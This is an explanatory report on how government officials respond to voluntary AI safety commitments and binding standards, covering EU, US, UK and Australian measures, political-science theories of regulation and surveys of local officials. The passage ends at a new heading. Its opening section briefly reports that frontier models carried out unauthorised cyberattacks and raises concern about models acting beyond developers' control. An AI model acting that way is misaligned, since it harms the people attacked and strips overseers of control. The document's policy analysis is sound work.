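# How government officials respond to mandatory AI safety standards and voluntary commitments

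## The measures and the officials who must act on them

AI safety policy is government policy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models. Officials worry, among other things, that the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could act in ways their developers cannot stop. By December 2026, frontier models had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

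Since 2023, governments have asked AI companies for voluntary commitments, passed laws that bind them, and set up public bodies to test their models. These measures depend on officials, meaning ministers and other elected office-holders, and the employees of departments, agencies and regulators. Officials have to put bills on the agenda and pass them, provide agencies with money and people who can test models, and be willing to penalise large companies. How far a measure gets depends on their decisions as well as on its design.

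### Promises, rules and tests

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a company or a state, that no law enforces. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that, according to AP, relied mainly on voluntary steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors, but a company that missed this deadline would not have broken any law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) classes such arrangements as "soft law" and notes that, officially, only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to keep their promises.

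A mandatory safety standard is a safety requirement in a law or binding order, with a legal consequence for breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is one example. *United States*, Tam's overview of the new American rules, explains that since January 2026 the act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

An evaluation mandate is a legal requirement to test AI models or have them tested. It can apply to developers, as in the European Union, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. It can also apply to public bodies, as in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs several departments to build a classified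 process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, but does not require developers to hand anything over.

Some testing bodies have no mandate over developers. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and advises government. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. A parliamentary committee found that, without a law on frontier AI, the British institute's work depends on the cooperation of the companies it tests (the committee's report is summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

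### Measures that are partly voluntary

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document attached to a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. Article 53 of the Act sets duties on documentation and copyright for providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act is rather vague about how companies should meet them, so Article 56 provides for a code that explains how. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with contributions from nearly 1,000 interested parties, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

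Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance in some other way, probably with more paperwork and less certainty about the outcome. Companies can also sign only part of the Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined the whole Code. Both remain subject to the Act, under which a provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. The White House accord is also called voluntary, but it differs from the Code because no statute backs its commitments if a company abandons them.

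American testing mixes voluntary and mandatory elements differently. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Yet on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company acted under pressure from the administration and objected to the process becoming a long-term default.

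*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, called the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, likewise described an involuntary system of preapproval. But a White House official told CNBC, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, that all cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

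Part of this dispute is about the word "voluntary". The tests under the order are legally voluntary, because a developer that declined them would not breach the order. How much refusing would harm a developer in practice is a question of fact, and OpenAI's conduct is decent evidence that at least one company expected enough harm to accept a process it disliked.

### What each official controls

A head of government controls the agenda, many appointments and the machinery of the executive. At the end of November 2026, for instance, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. He could do this without a vote, but a binding law on AI developers needs the legislature's approval in both Britain and the United States.

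Ministers run departments, and in parliamentary systems they usually bring the government's bills to the legislature. Many also hold delegated power, which means a statute lets a minister or agency make binding rules later without a new act. The AI Act gives the European Commission a power of this type. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute fell below the threshold in the law. Delegated power is important for AI because a threshold that made sense when legislators voted on it may be out of date by the time the rule applies.

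Legislators pass laws and approve funding, but they do not act as one body, and committees compete to protect their authority. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. In an exit poll from the election these leaders had just won, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

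Agency heads decide how their agency uses its powers. Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, wide discretion to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Agency heads can also lose their jobs quickly, as CAISI's director did within days of starting in April 2026.

Career staff test the models, know the most about them and draft the rules. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But staff seldom decide what happens to their findings. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two unnamed former officials who said that people at the centre had been told to report informally to a White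 House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research.

In the EU, the regulator that enforces rules against companies is the AI Office, part of the Commission. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI. The parliamentary committee wants one, separate from the AI Security Institute, with powers to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit the release of a model. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee's plan would have ministers decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the decision. In practice, governments don't separate these roles so clearly, often because one of the three bodies does not exist.

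### Binding companies and being bound

An official who writes a safety standard for AI developers imposes work and costs on others, but officials can also have to meet such requirements themselves. If a government orders its agencies to assess the AI systems they use, each agency head has to find the staff, fill in the forms and perhaps switch off a system that the agency likes. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts duties towards other states, and its ministers then have to carry them out at home. (Signature alone usually commits a state to much less.) The same official may not feel the same way about imposing requirements as about having to meet them.

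Executive Order 14409 gives officials a part in both voluntary and mandatory measures. Section 3 offers companies a voluntary framework. Section 2 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian federal agencies about defending their computer systems. Agencies cannot be held to their duties in the same way as companies, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Pressure on a slow agency therefore has to come from inside government.

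Liu traces an earlier case from cybersecurity that shows how such pressure can work. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, issued a Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance for private operators of infrastructure. Two years later the inspectors general who audit federal agencies began organising their annual questions around it. In 2017 an executive order and a White House budget memorandum gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework. An agency that did badly risked trouble with its technology budget, and its head was personally answerable. This made the framework compulsory for agencies, but it is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies as a whole. Liu attributes the difference to the executive's existing control over agencies' budgets and audits, which it did not have over private firms. This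 seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from agencies bound by a standard to companies bound by one.

### Uptake, and why an announcement is weak evidence of it

Uptake is how far officials turn a standard or commitment into action. It has seven steps, and a measure can fail at any of them.

1. Announce: an official declares in public that the government will act.
2. Consult: officials show their plans to companies, experts and the public, whose objections may sink a draft or hollow it out.
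3. Enact: a legislature passes a law, or an executive issues a binding order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of dangerous systems, entered the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and was still in committee four months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
4. Fund: somebody provides money and posts. Executive Order 14409 is "subject to the availability of appropriations", which Congress controls.
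5. Apply: an agency writes the guidance, hires the people and runs the tests.
6. Enforce: a regulator investigates breaches and penalises them. A power that no one expects the regulator to use may change little.
7. Retain: the measure survives a change of government or of mood. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI did not. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recalls.

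Officials do not always take the steps in this order. The Trump administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August 2026 without making it public, and in mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. By then, companies had been limiting releases at the government's request for months. A count of public announcements alone would have missed these requests, which were one of the more forceful interventions of the year.

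The more common error is to treat announcing a measure as carrying it out. Announcing is easy, and the harder parts, such as a fight in the legislature or a quarrel with a large employer, come later and often fall to other people. In 2012 President Barack Obama published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and promised to work with Congress to put its principles into law. His administration produced a draft act in 2015. Industry called it excessive, and consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes. According to Liu, nobody in Congress sponsored it or formally introduced it.

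When the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards for AI developers on 10 November 2026, the legislation that would create the regulator he described had yet to be enacted. He added that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI cyber breaches. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that one recommendation was to *consider* compulsory incident reporting and criminal penalties, so accepting it committed the government only to considering them. The separate promise of mandatory incident notification went further, but it also required legislation.

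An announcement is still some evidence, because it puts a position on record that opponents and journalists can quote back. But a vote, a budget line, a published rule with a date, or a fine is much better evidence, because each requires somebody to give something up.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.
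- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- January 2026: California's law on frontier AI takes effect.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary framework for early access to models.
- September 2026: Six technology chiefs sign a voluntary accord with Trump.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
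- 10 November 2026: Albanese announces mandatory safeguards and a regulator for Australia.
- Early December 2026: Three proposals for federal frontier AI laws are on the table in Congress, none of them enacted.

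## Theories of why officials prefer, postpone or resist binding rules

Officials can stop at any step between announcing a safety measure and keeping it, and political scientists and economists have several theories about why they do. Most of these theories are older than AI policy and grew out of work on American congressmen, welfare cuts, oil spills and toxic chemicals, so applying them to frontier models takes some interpretation. Nearly all of them can explain why a minister would choose a voluntary commitment over a law, but they differ more about what would change the minister's mind.

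### Credit and blame

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew tried to explain the behavior of members of Congress by assuming that they want re-election above all. One activity he described is credit claiming, which means acting so that people who matter politically believe the member personally caused the government to do something they like. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, quotes his reasoning that voters who think a member can "make pleasing things happen" will want to keep that member in office. Mayhew distinguished credit claiming from position-taking, where a politician is rewarded for saying something agreeable, whether or not any action follows.

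Officials find it hard to claim credit for safety policy because its success is an accident that did not occur. An official who wants credit should therefore favour measures that quickly produce something to show, like a summit or a signed accord, and be much less interested in funding inspectors afterwards. The reward may be smaller than officials suppose, though. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* found that little credit claiming reaches public awareness, even now that communication is cheap. But Mayhew's definition of credit claiming isn't limited to voters, and a senator might want credit from a donor or an advocacy group that follows AI bills closely.

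Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" that makes them more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same kind. Politicians who fear blame keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to somebody else, or join whichever side is obviously winning.

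Voters may blame a minister for an AI incident that the government failed to prevent, or for an AI rule that seems to eliminate jobs or drive a company abroad. A voluntary commitment gives some protection against both kinds of blame, because it costs companies little and lets the minister point to the company that broke its word if something goes wrong. Blame avoidance therefore leads to weak rules while the economic harm from regulation is more visible than the harm from AI, and to stronger rules when this reverses.

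Voters may not punish politicians in the way the theory assumes. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) noted then-recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting the welfare state, which had been the standard example of a politically dangerous policy. In experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves), people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who deflected it. Neither result refutes Weaver, because officials act on the punishment they expect, even if they are wrong to expect it. But officials who learned from these findings would be less afraid of putting their names on a binding rule.

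*From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of American asbestos policy, presents a model of how legislators' behavior changes over the life of a problem. In the model, they first claim credit openly, then claim it quietly, then begin to avoid blame, and finally do little except avoid blame. They also influence how much the public learns by making information harder or easier to obtain. The asbestos history fits the model, but a single case is fairly weak evidence. If AI policy followed the same course, officials who had celebrated AI investment would probably play down early signs of harm before they turned to regulation.

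### The number of people who must agree

Theories of credit and blame address what officials want, while *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) examines whether officials who want a change can get it. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is necessary to change a policy. Tsebelis argued that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each collective player becomes more united internally. He meant this to replace the usual comparisons of presidential with parliamentary systems, or of two-party with multiparty ones. The publisher's summary of his later book, *Veto Players*, gives the example of the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, and Denmark, which has one chamber and many strong parties. The two countries can be compared by counting their veto players and measuring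 the distance between those players' positions.

An American AI law must pass the House and the Senate and normally needs the president's signature. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass most of what it wants. If Britain has no binding law on frontier AI, ministers' preferences are therefore a better explanation than disagreement between institutions.

Veto player theory allows policy to change where there are many veto players, but only if all of them prefer the new policy to the existing one. When no specific law exists, quite different players may each prefer some law to none. The European Union's AI Act, which needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states, can therefore fit the theory even though it looks like a counterexample.

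Veto players also protect existing rules. President Trump could revoke President Biden's executive order on AI by himself because Biden had needed nobody else's consent to issue it, whereas a statute would have been harder to remove. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* reports that theorists usually infer from this kind of protection that countries with many veto players find it harder to adapt their policies than countries with few. This is a problem for AI policy, and delegating power only partly solves it, because every veto player must first agree to the delegation.

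### Incidents and windows

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect what governments discuss. He called these "focusing events", meaning events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The timing matters because it leaves officials and companies no chance to manage the news. Groups that already wanted a change can then use the event to argue that existing policy has failed.

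John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three "streams" that run mostly independently of each other: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have been working on, and the politics of elections and public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or an election can open a window, but a proposal has to be ready, since the window may close before officials can draft one.

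AI incidents fit Birkland's description unevenly. A model may break into a computer system without anybody noticing for days, and the company that made it may be the only one able to explain what happened. The harm may also be spread across many victims who don't know each other. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI testing with a regulator that cannot observe what models can do. The regulator has to respond to published scores, incident reports and media coverage, and it does so with increasingly strong interventions. Its inability to observe models directly is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about real regulators, but it is reasonable where developers have no duty to report. Under that assumption, a serious near miss inside a laboratory would have no effect on policy until someone disclosed it.

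### Capture and competition for investment

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry can obtain from government, like a subsidy. Companies want things only a state can give them, such as limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and campaign money. A few companies with a lot at stake also organise more easily than millions of people who would each lose a little. Stigler therefore expected regulation to serve the regulated industry, an outcome now called regulatory capture.

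Capture in this sense can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. A large AI developer might welcome a licence that costs more than a start-up can afford. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Most named agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials think about, as a channel of influence. Agenda-setting needs no bribe or threat, and it is likely to be strongest where a testing body depends on developers for access and technical knowledge.

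The theory is difficult to test. If a minister drops a rule after a company lobbies against it, the company may have captured the minister, or it may have been right that the rule was bad. A change that benefits the companies with the most access and has no good public justification would be better evidence of capture.

Officials may also weaken a rule without any lobbying, because they are competing with other governments for laboratories and data centres. Each government fears that companies will go where the rules are lighter, so each holds back even if all of them would prefer stricter rules everywhere. How strongly this affects officials depends on what they believe investors want. Bauerle Danzman and Slaski (2022) ran a survey experiment on officials who work to attract investment. They expected officials to believe more strongly in investment incentives if they had little private-sector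 experience, worked in an agency closely tied to the national bureaucracy, or had employers who judged them by the number of deals closed. Something similar seems plausible for safety rules, where an official who has to secure a data centre this year will probably overestimate how much a reporting duty deters investors.

This argument has an important limit. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) described how a large market can raise standards, because companies would rather meet its rules than lose its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, so a developer cannot escape its duties by moving its laboratory. The developer can delay a product in Europe, but then it loses sales. California also fits the original argument poorly, because it enacted a frontier AI law despite being home to several of the leading developers.

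### Tying a successor's hands

A government may say it will accept promises for now and legislate if companies break them. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why such threats are hard to believe. The best policy to announce in advance may not be the one a government wants to carry out later. Once companies have built their products and hired staff, legislating means overcoming their opposition, and forgiving one breach looks easier. Companies that foresee this have less reason to keep their promises. A statute that imposes duties automatically after a breach would be more credible, because it does not depend on a future minister's decision.

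Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), added the possibility of losing office. A group in power knows that its opponents may soon control whatever agency it creates, so it has a reason to write detailed duties, deadlines and procedures into law, even if these make the agency clumsy. An official who expects an opponent of AI regulation to take over should want a statute, while one who expects to stay, or who thinks the technology will change quickly, has more reason to keep discretion.

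This means that a minister who calls binding rules premature may want to avoid them altogether, or may only want to avoid fixing a threshold that will be out of date in two years. The minister's response to a law that delegates power can partly distinguish the two motives, since a minister worried only about flexibility should welcome a law that grants it.

### Firms that volunteer just enough

Companies can influence officials' decisions about binding rules before any bill exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves to pre-empt political action. In the model, consumers can get a law only if they pay to organise and campaign for it. Firms can voluntarily do enough that the remaining gain from a law isn't worth that cost to consumers.

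Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If firms do nothing, consumers campaign and gain 6 overall. If firms voluntarily provide safeguards worth 6, the law would add only 4, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile and firms have no reason to offer more. If campaigning cost only 2, firms would have to offer 8.

The model borrows from economic theory about how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. The firm usually does this by making entry less profitable for the competitor, but in this model it deters potential opponents by making them better off. Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases when the threat increased. This supports the claim that firms respond to political pressure, but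 it is not direct evidence that the reductions prevented any law.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments did not cover AI, and officials faced no consequences for their answers. Still, the result suggests that a pledge by all the leading AI developers would reduce demand for a law more than a pledge by half of them.

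Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offered an alternative to pre-emption as an explanation for agreements in which government gives firms publicity and modest help for meeting its goals. Officials may use such an agreement as a weak tool when political opposition has already made a stronger one infeasible. Both explanations end with a voluntary scheme and no law, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the scheme stopped a law that could have passed, as in pre-emption, or whether the law would have failed anyway.

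Volunteering may also postpone a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses a model of activists, firms and regulators to show that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Firms can also have motives other than pre-emption. Innes and Sam (2008) list several in their study of voluntary pollution reductions, including facing fewer inspections and avoiding liability. A firm that already meets a high standard may even hope that government will impose it on everyone, because this would raise its rivals' costs.

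### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers. Developers meet in pairs and compete over many rounds for a large prize, B. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p_r of a disaster that destroys all its gains. (This p_r is the risk from one developer's behaviour, and differs from the p in the worked example below.) Each round also brings smaller benefits, but these hardly matter in the case the paper studies because the prize is so large.

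Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they reach it s times as fast and lose it with probability p_r. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. However, an unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize. Because developers in the model tend to copy the strategies that earn most, this advantage means that safety prevails on its own only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

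With s = 1.5, the value in most of the simulations, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers take risks and are collectively better off for it. Above 0.78, they choose safety without encouragement. Between the two, they would all be better off choosing safety but tend to take risks, so the case for intervention in the model is in this range.

In this model, if punishment is effective and puts little burden on the punisher, punishing every unsafe developer also suppresses risk-taking when the level of risk is below 0.33, where risk-taking is the better outcome. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the middle range, but it would have to know the level of risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology.

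Their alternative lets developers choose whether to commit to safety. A commitment takes effect only if both developers in a pair accept it. If one then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish the violator by slowing it down. Developers that never committed are not punished. When developers punish each other, the most successful strategy in the lower part of the middle range of risk is to commit to safety, keep the commitment with others who have made it, punish those who break it, and take risks against those who refused, so that refusers gain no speed advantage. At low risk, open risk-takers dominate, and at high risk, safe developers dominate whether or not they commit. The outcome was close to the desired one in all three ranges.

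The paper's result depends on sanctions, although its title could suggest an argument for leaving companies to their promises. When punishers lost a lot by punishing a cheat, developers that promised safety and then ignored it began to appear. When an outside institution did the punishing, halving the penalty reduced over-regulation but also reduced safety in the middle range. Developers in the model choose whether to make a commitment but can be punished for breaking it, unlike companies that make a pledge no law enforces. The model also differs from the EU's Code of Practice, because a company that refuses the Code still has duties under the AI Act.

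Two assumptions limit what the model can say about public policy. The first is that in a disaster the reckless developer loses its own gains and nobody else is harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model. If disasters also hurt the public, the range in which risk-taking is desirable would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing. The second is that the outside institution always punishes a breach. It faces no budget limits, lobbying or elections, so the model leaves out what the other theories try to explain.

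### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers come from no data. A minister can do nothing, arrange voluntary commitments, or pass binding rules. Let p be the chance of a visible AI incident while the minister is in office. The minister wants to minimise

p × blame + political cost.

Blame after an incident is 10 with no policy, 7 with voluntary commitments and 4 with binding rules. The political downside of these options is 0, 0.2 and 1.5, respectively. The last column of the table shows voluntary commitments after the public has seen them fail. They then protect the minister less, and blame rises from 7 to 9.

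| p | No policy | Voluntary commitments | Binding rules | Voluntary commitments, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 3.70 | 3.50 | 4.70 |

At p = 0.1, voluntary commitments are the minister's best option. Binding rules become better when p rises above 0.43, the solution to 7p + 0.2 = 4p + 1.5. When p is below about 0.07, doing nothing is best.

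If the voluntary scheme fails in public, the equation becomes 9p + 0.2 = 4p + 1.5, and the threshold for binding rules falls to 0.26. A minister who puts the chance of an incident at 30% now prefers a law, although the chance has not changed. But a minister who puts it at 10% now does best with no policy, because the discredited scheme offers too little protection to justify even its small cost. A failed commitment therefore helps the case for binding rules only among officials who already take the risk fairly seriously.

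The largest omission is the policies' effect on p, which is the same under all three even though safety rules are meant to change it. If binding rules halved p, the minister would prefer them to the original voluntary scheme once p under that scheme exceeded 0.26, instead of 0.43. However, p is the chance of a visible incident, and a law that makes companies report accidents could increase it. If the law raised p from 0.5 to 0.75, binding rules would cost 4.5, compared with 3.7 for voluntary commitments, under which p would stay at 0.5. The minister would then avoid the law partly because it revealed more accidents.

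The example also leaves out timing. A law hurts the minister politically at once, while an incident may happen under a successor. If the minister expects to face only half of the blame while in office, the threshold for binding rules rises from 0.43 to 0.87. The formula also omits credit, public harm beyond its effect on the minister, and other veto players who could block the bill. The ranking of blame is open to question too, since voters might be angrier with a minister whose law failed than with one who had relied on promises.

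### Predictions that tell the theories apart

- Credit claiming: Officials favour measures that they can announce quickly under their own names, and lose interest when the work turns to funding and enforcement. It would count against this if they regularly spent money and effort on enforcement that no voter, donor or interest group noticed.
- Blame avoidance: Officials move towards binding rules when the public begins to notice harm from AI more than the costs of regulating it. Officials who imposed unpopular rules before any such shift, and defended them as their own decision, would be evidence against it.
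- Veto players: Where officials want similar things, laws pass more slowly if more bodies must agree, but last longer. The theory would be in trouble if statutes that several bodies had approved disappeared as easily as executive orders.
- Focusing events and policy windows: Action rises soon after a sudden public harm, and officials adopt proposals that somebody had already drafted. The observation to look for on the other side is a major, widely reported incident, with a bill ready and leaders in favour, after which nothing moves.
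- Regulatory capture: Rules change during drafting in ways that benefit the companies with the most access to officials. It would count against capture if officials put the heaviest costs on those companies, over their objections and without giving them an advantage over smaller rivals.
- Competition for investment: Governments that host or court AI companies resist binding rules most, and weaken them when a rival jurisdiction does. If the places with the most investment to lose repeatedly legislated first, this theory would explain little.
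- Credible commitment: Supporters of regulation who expect to lose office try to put rules into statute, while those who expect to stay keep their discretion. Departing supporters who had the votes for a statute but settled for an order that a successor could revoke would contradict it.
- Pre-emption: A bill that could have passed loses official support after an industry-wide pledge, and regains it if the pledge collapses. If support for the bill was the same before and after the pledge, or the bill was already dead, Lyon's explanation fits better.
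- Sanctioned commitments, as in the model by Han and colleagues: Companies keep their promises more often where somebody can and does punish a breach. Equal compliance with and without sanctions, among companies under similar competitive pressure, would count against it.

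## Surveys of officials and a field experiment on state legislators

Theories about why officials avoid binding rules rest on claims about what officials want and fear. Researchers can check such claims by asking officials directly, or by sending them something and recording how they react. They have done both with American local and state officials, mostly between 2021 and 2023, before the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. The results therefore reflect an earlier stage in the debate. Most of these officials also worked outside the national governments that now negotiate with AI developers.

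### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey waves of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in surveys of local and state officials, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI among other causes, funded the research and so had an interest in the subject, but the researchers filed their analysis plan before they looked at the results.

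Most respondents came from small places. Half of the municipal officials in the 2022 sample served about 5,000 people or fewer. Across both waves, 57% of respondents were Republicans and 36% were Democrats.

The main question was how far respondents agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government", on a five-point scale. Over the two waves together, 64% agreed and 16% disagreed. Nearly all the others must have been neutral, because there was no "don't know" option. Agreement rose sharply between the waves:

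| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans than the 2022 sample, so a change in the mix of parties cannot explain the rise. But different people answered each time, so the survey cannot show that any individual official changed their mind. Hatz and colleagues also accept that something other than ChatGPT may have caused the rise. If ChatGPT did cause it, officials' support for regulation grew without a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since the release of a popular product isn't a disaster.

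The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. But the regression analysis found no statistically significant difference between the increases among Republicans and Democrats, so the evidence that the gap narrowed is weaker than it looks. The overall increase and the gap between the parties were both statistically significant.

Respondents also said whether particular federal policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Eighty percent supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 72% supported regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Smaller majorities favoured stronger antitrust policy, stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and audits for bias in hiring systems. Universal basic income was the only proposal that a majority opposed.

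Support for these particular measures did not change significantly between the waves, even though support for regulation in general jumped. One possible reason is that each respondent saw only five of the fifteen measures, so each measure received roughly 340 answers and changes were harder to detect. For the item on safe, robust and fair systems, plausible changes ranged from a small fall to a rise almost as large as the one on the general question. Another possible reason is that support for a broad statement about regulation shifts with the public mood more readily than support for a specific proposal. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but the second would give less reason to expect the 2023 jump to lead to laws.

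The wording made it easy to express support, because it's hard to object to AI systems being safe and the question mentioned no cost, no regulator and no company that might move jobs elsewhere. Most respondents also expected somebody else to write and enforce the rules. Fifty-seven percent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

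One of the fifteen measures, federal legislation on how local governments use AI, would have bound the respondents' own governments. It isn't among the six that Hatz and colleagues list as having majority support. This weakly suggests that officials prefer rules for companies to rules for themselves, but a local official who distrusts the federal government in general would give the same answer.

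Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, and most respondents foresaw more surveillance and misinformation. The parties differed much more about what government should do, including about rules for safe, robust and fair systems. Persuading Republican officials that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to persuade them that a law is needed.

The survey also included a small experiment. Before rating AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100, a randomly chosen group read a reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder had no statistically significant effect on the ratings. Between the survey's waves, the share of respondents who expected a negative effect from AI rose from 35% to 55%.

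### How state legislators wanted AI regulated

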